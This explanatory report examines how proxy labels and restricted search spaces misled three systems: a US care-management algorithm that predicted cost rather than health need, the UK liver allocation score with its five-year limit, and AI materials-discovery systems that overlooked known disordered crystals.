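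The same research group found a similar mismatch in emergency departments. Nearly all US emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgment with a guess at how many resources the patient will use. Ideally, the index would measure whether the patient has a condition that cannot wait. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers looked for those conditions in the records. The index identified them much more often in White patients than in Black patients. The audit counted missed cases instead of comparing averages because a missed emergency can do far more harm than an unnecessary quick assessment.

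### What people did about the gap

Doctors reviewed every patient whose care-management score was above the 55th percentile, so they could have corrected for the scores' bias, but they changed little. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random within each score band at that band's actual enrollment rate. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with undoing a small part of the bias, but the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant in their own test. If the program had enrolled the same number of patients by worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black.

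After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

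Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test measured health. But the improvement didn't require a new kind of model or adjusting the scores by race. The paper describes an experiment, which it hoped would lead to the change being built into a later version of the product, so it doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards.

### The case for predicting cost

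Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers record it for every claim, in the same units for everybody. "Health needs" is vague and hard to quantify, which *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) gives as part of the reason for using cost. The program also aimed to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills might offer the largest savings. Predicting cost was standard across the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged them by how well they did so. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for need from those who want to find expensive patients to reduce spending, and recommends a different label where need matters most.

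The way these programs save money weakens the budget argument. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, they mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Any savings would therefore come from avoidable costs, and the total-cost model was not the best at finding those. Its top group accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for the model that predicted them directly and 18.2% for the chronic conditions model. A health system whose only goal was to prevent expensive emergencies would have lost almost nothing by ranking patients on illness instead of total cost. Total cost remains a sensible label for an insurer that wants to forecast its spending, which is a different task from deciding which patients should get a nurse.

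Cost is also a poor measure of need for people who need treatment and don't get it, because they appear in the claims data as costing nothing. Using chronic conditions as the measure has a milder form of this problem, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The *Playbook* acknowledges this and recommends checking several measures of health against one another.

One of its examples is a program for people with diabetes. A model that learns from all patients will treat those who never had their blood sugar tested as if it were low. The organization running the program instead trained its model only on patients with test results, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk. In early results, the patients the model flagged were disproportionately people of color and people in poorer neighborhoods.

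### Later research on label choice

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows how misleading diagnoses can be as labels for illness. A model trained to predict diagnosed diabetes from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index underestimated the risk of having diabetes in every group, with the largest errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital in the 2019 study also missed more illness among its Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was wider than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions.

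*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern in a nationally representative survey, so the finding about cost does not depend on one hospital. Models that predicted high spending inherited the bias. Simple statistical corrections reduced the difference in health between Black and White patients in the top tenth of predictions, though unlike changing the label, they do not address the cause.

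Sometimes cost is the only label available. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained simple and complex models on future cost and tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some predictors could make the ranking more accurate and fairer. A predictor can help forecast cost because it reflects access to care, and in that case including it makes the ranking match illness less closely.

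Other work has reduced the data the audit needs and extended it to smaller groups of patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for choosing among the same three labels and found that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased one. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or chronic conditions. The choice of label accounted for a gap of 0.47 conditions, in a population that averaged 1.35. A search for smaller groups of patients where a model went wrong flagged none for the model that predicted conditions, but there was a clear difference between the two models among patients with high blood pressure.

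Reanalyses like these are probably less independent than they appear. The original patient records are confidential, so outsiders are likely to be using the synthetic dataset that the 2019 team released in their place. The survey and the manufacturer's national data are better evidence that the problem is widespread.

### US rules in 2026

Federal law has no general requirement that hospitals check whether a tool predicts what they need to know. The closest requirement is a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs. The rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024), requires hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from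 using those tools.

The care-management software did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so the rule would seem to cover it, though only because of those inputs. If a tool had the same biased label but used neither age nor sex, the duty to identify it might not apply, although the general ban on discrimination still would. A court has struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age and disability.

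In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect without proof of a discriminatory purpose. The department will now treat statistical disparities only as evidence of intent to discriminate. This matters for label choice because the 2019 study found a large effect and no sign that anybody intended it. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that individuals already had no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI and that the change does not affect other statutes.

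Buyers of medical software will also be entitled to less information. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) describes a federal rule, published in October and effective on December 28, 2026, that removes some certification requirements for health record systems. To be certified, systems will no longer have to support "source attributes", which describe how a decision support tool was made and tested, and developers will no longer have to manage the tools' risks. Customer contracts, nondiscrimination laws and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration requirements will still apply. A hospital that wants to know whether its "risk score" predicts illness or spending may have to require that information in its contract.

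## The UK liver allocation score and its five-year limit

The United Kingdom has fewer donated livers than people who need one. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has used a statistical score to choose which adult on the waiting list gets the first offer of many of these livers. The aim is to give each liver to the patient who will gain the most life from it. But the score counts only the first five years, so it leaves out the later decades that a transplant might add to a young patient's life.

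### How the score ranks patients

Under the old rules, the donor's local transplant centre got the first offer. It usually chose its sickest suitable patient, using UKELD, a formula that measures the severity of liver disease from a few blood tests. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of NHS Blood and Transplant slides for hospital staff, describes the system that replaced those rules. Livers donated after brain death now go into a national pool. Emergency cases and a few other groups come first. A computer then scores the remaining adults who have chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. Staff offer the organ to the patient with the highest score, and go down the list if that patient's doctors decline.

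The scheme still does not cover livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, and transplant centres choose who gets them. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

The Transplant Benefit Score combines two statistical models. One predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other predicts survival after a transplant of the particular liver on offer. Each prediction is a curve that gives the probability of being alive at each later date. The area under such a curve, up to some date, is the average time that similar patients live before that date. The score is the area between the two curves over five years:

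score = ∫₀⁵ [A(t) − B(t)] dt

Here A(t) is the probability of being alive t years after a transplant, and B(t) is the probability of being alive after t years without one. The score is in days, so it cannot exceed about 1,826.

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes the score more loosely, as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. By that measure, two patients who would certainly die without a transplant, one next month and the other in four years, have equal need, because neither would be alive at year five. The actual score is based on the area between the two survival curves, which puts their need almost four years apart. Neither measure counts survival beyond five years.

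### What the limit does to the ranking

Suppose one liver would suit two patients whose survival we can forecast exactly. The younger patient would live 4 years without a transplant and 30 with one, a gain of 26 years. The older patient would live 1 year without a transplant and 8 with one, a gain of 7. Under a five-year limit, the younger patient's 30 years count as 5, so the gain shrinks to 1 year. The older patient's 8 years also count as 5, for a gain of 4, so the older patient ranks first.

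A somewhat longer limit would not restore the original order:

| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 11 | 7 |
| No limit | 26 | 7 |

The two patients tie at 11 years. Even a ten-year limit would favour the older one.

The developers chose a five-year limit because they had five-year survival data. They settled on the score in 2014, using data on patients who had joined the list or received a transplant between 2006 and 2012, so they could have followed even the earliest recipients for only about eight years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. They also reproduce a patient group's 2015 objection, submitted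 three years before the launch. The group warned that the limit would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain, and that the proposal ignored what a long wait does to a young person's career and family life.

The five-year limit also makes the score rank patients mostly by how soon they would die without a transplant, which transplant doctors call need. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so expected survival after a transplant, counted within the five-year window, is roughly 4.5 years for most groups of patients. If that number hardly varies, the score is close to 4.5 years minus the time the patient would live without a transplant, so how long they would live with one has little effect on their ranking.

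### The simulations behind the scheme

The designers simulated three ways of allocating livers from 629 donors among 1,287 patients who joined the waiting list in 2013, and compared the results with the existing rules. The simulations offered each liver to the patient with the shortest predicted survival without it (need), the longest predicted survival with it (utility), or the largest difference between the two (benefit).

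| Rule | Died, or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

NHS Blood and Transplant forecast that the new scheme would save 45 more lives a year, the difference between 93 and 48. But ranking by need alone achieved the same reduction in deaths and 606 of the 681 extra patient-years (89%). Predicting survival after the transplant, the main argument for a benefit score, added only the other 75 patient-years.

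The comparison probably had the same five-year limit as the score. If it had counted later years, its best total, about 4.1 years per patient, would be very low for a group in which almost half received a transplant. If the limit did apply, a rule that gave a liver to someone who would live another 30 years got no credit for the years after the fifth, and the simulation could not have shown how many years of life were lost because of the limit.

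### Patients with liver cancer

Because the score depends so heavily on the waiting-list model, an error in the model could move patients far up or down the list. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported such an error in a letter in *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. All else being equal, the model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than a patient without cancer. This reduced the cancer patient's estimated benefit from a transplant, and therefore their score. In the scheme's first three years, apart from when the pandemic suspended it, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

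Reviewers can look for this kind of fault without understanding the equations. They change one input in a patient's record and check whether the output moves in a direction a doctor would find plausible. For example, adding cancer to the record should not lengthen predicted survival. Testing each model separately as well as the final score helps, because two faults can cancel out when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

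The problem would have been hard to find by reading the equations, because the designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. For survival on the list, they used 660 registrations with cancer and 3,859 without. Recording a cancer diagnosis switches the calculation to a different set of equations, so there is no single number for the effect of cancer that a reader might have noticed was odd. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways, so the model could have learned a real difference between the two groups and still given absurd results for an individual. They compare it to an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them to intensive care.

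People can disagree about what is plausible, though. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues replied to the letter in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). According to a reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the reply pointed out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify a low overall score for some of these patients. It is a weaker defence of the prediction that Attia and colleagues criticized, because that prediction concerns survival without a transplant and compares patients whose livers are in the same condition.

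NHS Blood and Transplant had already re-estimated the models in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. Narayanan and colleagues attribute that revision to the cancer problem. It is less clear whether the change worked. In April 2025, seven patient groups were still asking for an update on its effect in a joint statement published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

### Younger patients

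The researchers behind the letter turned to age in 2024. They took ages and blood results from 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended Edinburgh's transplant unit since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers filled in the score's remaining inputs with representative synthetic data and calculated what each patient would have scored. The medians for two age groups were:

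| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients' livers were no worse than the younger patients', by UKELD or by the two equivalent measures used elsewhere, but their median allocation score was almost twice as high. Three-quarters of the older group scored at least 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger group scored no more than 1,095. Some older patients could have expected an offer with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for joining the list, but many younger patients would have needed one above 60, which indicates very urgent disease.

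Nearly all of the difference comes from the waiting-list model. The two groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant, but by only 26 days after one. The waiting-list model therefore gives older patients a large advantage, and the five-year limit leaves out the decades of extra life for younger patients that would otherwise have counted against it.

The 598-day figure may be too high, since the researchers warn of biases in the waiting-list data. One likely source of bias is that, under the old system, centres gave livers to their sickest patients first, so the records seldom show how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. The study also calculated scores but did not track patients' outcomes, so it cannot show how accurate the predictions were.

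Waiting times support the same conclusion. The BBC found that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, as TechInformed reported. Some of that gap predates the score, since patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days before 2018, about 40 more than the over-60s. TechInformed also gives a current gap of over 200 days, presumably for that narrower age group. These averages don't account for how ill the patients were, so they are weaker evidence about the score than the Edinburgh comparison, which found equal severity but unequal scores.

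### The case for the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC in response that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives, as quoted by Super Punch (2024). There is good evidence that the system saved lives, at least in the early years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, compared patients before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining it, and survival after transplants did not get worse.

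Later figures are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme 48 Month Monitoring Report* found that between 3% and 5% of patients died or became too ill within three months of joining the list, compared with 6% before the scheme. But the ninety-month review puts the one-year figure at 6% to 12%, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before. The pandemic may account for some of the bad years. It is also hard to tell how much the score contributed to the early improvement, because the country began sharing livers nationally at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need explain most of the improvement, and the simulation results are consistent with this.

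The scheme also evened out death rates on the waiting list across age groups by allocating more livers to older patients and fewer to younger ones. Someone who thinks every death on the list matters equally could reasonably call that a success.

Another argument for putting the older patient first is that the younger patient can wait four years for another liver, while the older patient can wait only one. If a second liver arrives in the third year, giving the first to the older patient saves both. A score with no time limit would not account for this either, because it compares a transplant now with no transplant ever. Removing the cap would therefore not guarantee the best use of the livers.

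The strength of that argument depends on what happens to people while they wait. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told the BBC that younger patients deteriorate on the list, which jeopardizes their chances of a successful transplant, and that some die without one. Others survive, but their quality of life suffers. In PSC Support's joint statement, a patient who was 39 at the time of the transplant describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second. Another, who was 27, had secretly planned how to end their life if it got any worse. The score does not measure quality of life, and counting ten or twenty years instead of five would not change that.

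### How people found the problem, and why monitoring did not settle it

Patients brought up the five-year limit in 2015, while the designers were consulting on the scheme, but the limit stayed. The wider public heard about it mainly through a *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023, which Narayanan and colleagues recount. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that a score would determine her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and there was no way to appeal.

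She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who also worked on the cancer and age studies. It let her run the one-input check herself, by entering different values and seeing how the score changed. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That seems too strong, because a quarter of the younger patients in the Edinburgh study scored above 1,095, but the odds were clearly against them.

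Changing the age in such a calculator shows that the score rises with age, but whether that is plausible depends on what the score is for. A doctor who takes it as a measure of need would expect older patients to score higher, while one who takes it as a measure of life gained would expect them to score lower. As with the label audit of the American care-management software, somebody has to say what the score ought to measure before this check can show whether it is plausible. Narayanan and colleagues note that public information about the scheme emphasized the list of inputs, when the more important question was what the models predicted.

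NHS Blood and Transplant monitored the scheme closely throughout. The ninety-month review covers registrations, offers, transplants, deaths and removals within two years of joining the list, and survival up to one year after a transplant. It also shows that the age mix of people receiving livers from the national pool had changed by more than chance would explain. But none of the outcomes it tracks could show whether that change was good or bad. A young patient who is still alive and waiting after two years does not count as a death or a removal, and a survival figure that stops after one year leaves out the decades of life lost to a late or missed transplant.

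Monitoring worked much better on other kinds of fault. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally altered which patients appeared on the liver list. Staff removed this execution error eight days later. Monitoring also led to the adjustment for patients with cancer. The five-year limit was different because the software was working as its designers intended. Even the developers seem to have underrated the problem. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a 2024 paper about the score lists the cap among its limitations without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

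### What had changed by late 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the scheme several times. It re-estimated the models in 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital. It also raised from 3% to 10% the share of livers set aside for patients with rarer conditions, who queue by waiting time. None of these adjustments changed the five-year limit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score and lists age among the inputs.

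A formal review that considered the views of patients and doctors proposed a larger change. *NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support, outlines the review's September 2025 draft. The charity supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The draft recommended a score for need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It also recommended that age no longer be used as an "unadjusted variable", that patients be able to appeal, and that anyone affected be able to use an official calculator.

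In April the patient groups had asked for more weight on the years gained after the fifth, so a score for need is not quite what they requested. But it has practical advantages. According to the British Liver Trust, doctors can tell fairly well who is likely to die without a transplant, but find it hard to predict how long a recipient will live. A need score could also help younger patients without forecasting long-term survival, since the two age groups in Edinburgh had the same median UKELD. Accounting for quality of life will be harder, because the review found that no well-tested measure exists for this purpose.

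PSC Support worried mainly about delay. The charity noted that some changes the scheme's advisers had agreed had still not been made after more than five years. It also asked that, until a new system had proved fair, transplant centres keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Doctors had used those livers to help some of the patients whom the score disadvantaged.

In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that its implementation would be led by Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the researchers who had reported the cancer and age problems. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way of matching livers to patients, and as of early December 2026 no replacement appears to be in use.

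## Materials discovery that considered only perfectly ordered crystals

The five-year limit in the liver score was a gap in the objective, while a similar problem in computational materials science came from the search space, which contained only crystals with every atom in its own fixed place. Many real crystals are disordered. As a result, AI systems have predicted "new" compounds that chemists already knew in a disordered form, and a robotic laboratory has reported making such "new" compounds.

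### How a computer predicts a compound

An inorganic crystal such as table salt consists of a small arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. To look for new crystals, researchers choose an arrangement, often by swapping elements in a known one, and calculate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation in quantum mechanics. They then compare this energy with those of competing compounds made from the same elements, alone and in combination. If no competitor or combination of competitors has a lower energy, the compound lies on the "convex hull" and counts as stable. The Materials Project, a large public database, holds the results of many such calculations.

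DFT needs a whole atom of one element at every position. In a solid mixture of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, however, sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same regular pattern of sites, so chemists describe each of these sites as, say, 70% sodium and 30% potassium. This is called compositional disorder. *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* (2026) reports that nearly 50% of the experimentally verified structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals that people have made, have some disorder in how atoms occupy their sites.

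Ways of approximating disorder have existed for decades. Some replace the mixed atoms with an imaginary average atom, which can give very inaccurate results. Others calculate many arrangements of whole atoms in a larger repeating unit, which takes much more computing. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, write that to their knowledge the Materials Project uses none of these methods. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades is therefore missing from its calculations, while an ordered version of it may appear there as a predicted material that nobody has yet made.

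### What mixing is worth in a furnace

DFT calculations normally describe a crystal at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic compounds in a furnace, where heat favours disorder. Suppose two elements, in equal amounts, share N sites. There are roughly 2^N ways to arrange them, compared with only one in a perfectly ordered crystal. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the logarithm of the number of arrangements:

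S = k ln(2^N) = N k ln 2

For one mole of sites this equals R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, or about 5.8 joules per mole per kelvin. A material tends towards the state with the lowest free energy, which is its energy minus temperature times entropy. At 1,300 K, a typical furnace temperature for oxides, the entropy of mixing lowers the free energy by about 7,500 joules per mole, or 78 meV per shared site. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a convenient unit for single atoms.)

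Researchers usually state stability per atom, so the gain is divided among all the atoms in the formula. In MgTi₂NiO₆, magnesium and nickel can share two of every ten atomic sites, and complete mixing lowers the free energy by about 16 meV per atom. In Mg₃NiO₄, they can share four of every eight sites, in a ratio of three to one, and mixing lowers it by about 31 meV per atom. Both compounds were targets of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, whose researchers selected compounds predicted to lie on the convex hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. The calculations behind those predictions ignored mixing, even though its effect in both compounds is larger than the 10 meV margin.

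Mixing also raises the crystal's energy, because some atoms end up next to neighbours with which they bond less favourably. If two elements differ greatly in size or charge, this increase outweighs the effect of entropy and the crystal stays ordered. Strontium and titanium, for example, hardly ever swap places in SrTiO₃. Magnesium and nickel are much more alike, so they swap places more easily. The entropy figure is reason to think that a search limited to ordered structures may pick the wrong one, but it isn't enough on its own to predict that a given compound will be disordered.

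### The A-Lab and its 41 compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers had started with Materials Project entries marked "theoretical", meaning that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) had no matching structure. This filter was a poor test of novelty because the ordered version of a known disordered compound can look new. Extra searching would not have helped, whereas the AI research agents that neglected a narrow peak could have measured there.

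For each target, machine-learning models proposed recipes based on more than 24,000 publications. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software identified the compounds in the sample and estimated their amounts. If the target made up half the sample or less, another algorithm suggested a different recipe.

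The A-Lab used Rietveld refinement to confirm what the sample contained. This method adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Szymanski and colleagues had trained the refinement program by rewarding it for reducing a single measure of mismatch. That measure is a proxy for having the right structure, because a low value means that the proposed structure fits, but a structure that nobody proposed might fit just as well. The lab had no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so it compared the samples with the computed, ordered versions. When the automated fit was poor and the researchers suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version by hand and counted a match as a success.

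### What experts found in the diffraction patterns

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticized the analysis on X. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed a fuller study with him. They and their colleagues posted it in January 2024 and published the final version in March. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

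Leeman and colleagues digitized the published diffraction plots and refitted them, this time testing known compounds as well as the targets. If two elements take separate sites instead of sharing them, the repeating unit usually becomes larger or less symmetrical. This can add peaks to the pattern or change their heights, so an expert knows where to look for evidence of ordering.

An ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce a diffraction peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern had none there. The size of the repeating unit was also about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. The pattern for Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ also lacked a strong peak that ordering would have produced at 17.9 degrees.

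Other cases were less clear. The ordered and disordered forms of MgTi₂NiO₆ have almost identical diffraction patterns, with very small differences in peak height. A known disordered compound with 2% nickel oxide fit the data adequately, so Leeman and colleagues preferred that explanation. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main sign of ordering would have been a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10 degrees.

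Five more targets were ordered versions of lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in 1985 and 1986 as disordered. These oxides are related to the pigment Naples Yellow.

For 24 of the 36 samples that contained more than 50% of the target according to the A-Lab, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and there was no evidence that the atoms had ordered. Eighteen samples had very poor fits, eight were fitted with a different structure from the predicted one, and three were compounds that chemists had already reported in the predicted form. Some samples had several of these problems.

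The re-analysis rules out the ordered structure for some compounds, but for others it shows only that the evidence was too weak. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge this and say that other recipes might produce the ordered forms. Their digitized data were also of lower quality than the original measurements. But anyone who claims a new compound has to show that known compounds don't explain the data, and the 2023 paper had not done so.

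This kind of check can find a gap in the search space because the expert considers structures that the search left out. X-rays sometimes can't show whether a crystal is ordered, since elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them almost equally. Neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish such elements, and separate measurements of composition can show whether they are present. The main drawback of expert review is speed, because a robotic laboratory may end up no faster than an ordinary one if a person has to examine every pattern.

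### The correction, and why the counts differ

In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* on January 19, 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", although a one-line summary in the corrected article still mentions 41 novel compounds.

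The number 36 appears in both the critique and the correction, but it refers to different sets of compounds:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Targets that the A-Lab originally reported making on its own |
| 43 of 58 | The same 41, plus two that needed human help |
| 36 and 7 | Those 43, divided by Leeman and colleagues into samples with more and less than 50% of the target |
| 3 of 58 | Targets that Leeman and colleagues accept as correctly made, none of them new |
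| 36 of 57 | The original 41, minus the removed compound and the four inconclusive ones |

Most of the gap between 3 and 36 comes from different definitions of success. Szymanski and colleagues count a product as a success if it has the target's composition and crystal structure, even if elements share sites. Mg₃NiO₄ meets this definition, although it has none of the predicted ordering. The two groups also disagree somewhat about the data, since Leeman and colleagues thought many samples were mixtures of other known compounds. The correction should carry more weight on that point, because it used the original measurements and compared the targets with known alternatives.

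The corrected paper also nearly settles how many of the compounds were new. Szymanski and colleagues added a table of earlier research on 42 compounds that the A-Lab made or may have made, including the two that needed human help. For 38 of them, the table lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition, often with disorder, though one of these reports appeared after the A-Lab paper was submitted. The four with no earlier report are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Leeman and colleagues had judged that the original fits for the last three were too poor to be evidence of anything, and that the expected pattern for CaNi(PO₃)₄ was almost identical to that of a known compound without calcium. The new fits may have strengthened the case for some of the four, but at most a handful of the original 41 compounds were new.

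### Does a disordered product count?

Szymanski and colleagues argue that a database entry indicates a composition and a general structure worth making, not the exact position of every atom. Density functional theory (DFT) can't represent partial atoms, so databases have to list an ordered structure even for a compound that would form with some disorder. The group points out that computational searches commonly work this way. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to match the best human analysis.

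Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder changes how a material behaves. The degree of disorder determines magnetic and electrical properties in spinels, a common family of oxides, and also affects catalysis in perovskites, another family. A researcher who chose an ordered compound for a calculated property could end up with a material that lacks that property.

Counting a disordered sample as the target is reasonable for testing whether a robot can work out how to make a compound without having seen a recipe. The A-Lab did fairly well on that test, succeeding with 36 of 57 targets. But this definition undermines the claim of discovery, because by that definition the chemists who made the disordered compound decades earlier had already made the target.

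### GNoME's predicted crystals

GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, works on a much larger scale. It uses machine learning to propose crystals and DFT to check their stability. In 2023 its developers reported 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known competitors, and nearly 400,000 of these remained stable after comparison with one another. Aykol (2024), a member of the DeepMind team, reported in slides that 736 of the predicted materials had already been made in experiments, so some of the predictions are clearly right.

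Cheetham and Seshadri (*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, 2024) examined the database of 384,870 stable structures and found signs of artificial ordering throughout. Many entries put different rare-earth metals on separate sites, although these elements are so similar that they almost always mix. For example, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ looks like a complicated new alloy, but if its terbium, holmium and thulium atoms share sites, it is a variant of a well-known family with three rare-earth atoms for each cobalt atom.

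They also compared the symmetry of the predicted crystals with that of real ones. The four most common symmetry types in the GNoME database account for about 34% of its entries, and none has a centre of symmetry. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. Separating similar atoms onto different sites lowers symmetry, so artificial ordering would produce this pattern. This comparison is probably the best evidence that the problem is widespread, because it covers the whole database rather than examples chosen by a critic.

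Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found a matching structure in the ICSD for every one, usually with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of all entries had such a match, the chance of finding ten out of ten would be under 5%. A compound with a known structure can still be new if its elements are different. Cheetham and Seshadri consider the predicted compositions credible, but they found nothing strikingly new.

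GNoME's objective was also incomplete because it covered stability but not whether anyone could obtain a material's ingredients or use the material. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities.

### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

In January 2025, Microsoft researchers presented MatterGen, which generates crystal structures with requested properties. To demonstrate it, they had it propose a material that would strongly resist compression, then made one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆. They acknowledged that the product was disordered but still described it as new, after comparing it with a reference collection that included the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD).

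*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) identifies MatterGen's prediction as a known material. In 1971, chemists reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and its structure was worked out in 1972. MatterGen's reference collection contained that structure, and its training data included three ordered versions of the same compound. The automated comparison did not recognize the match because the prediction was ordered and because the same crystal can have several equivalent descriptions.

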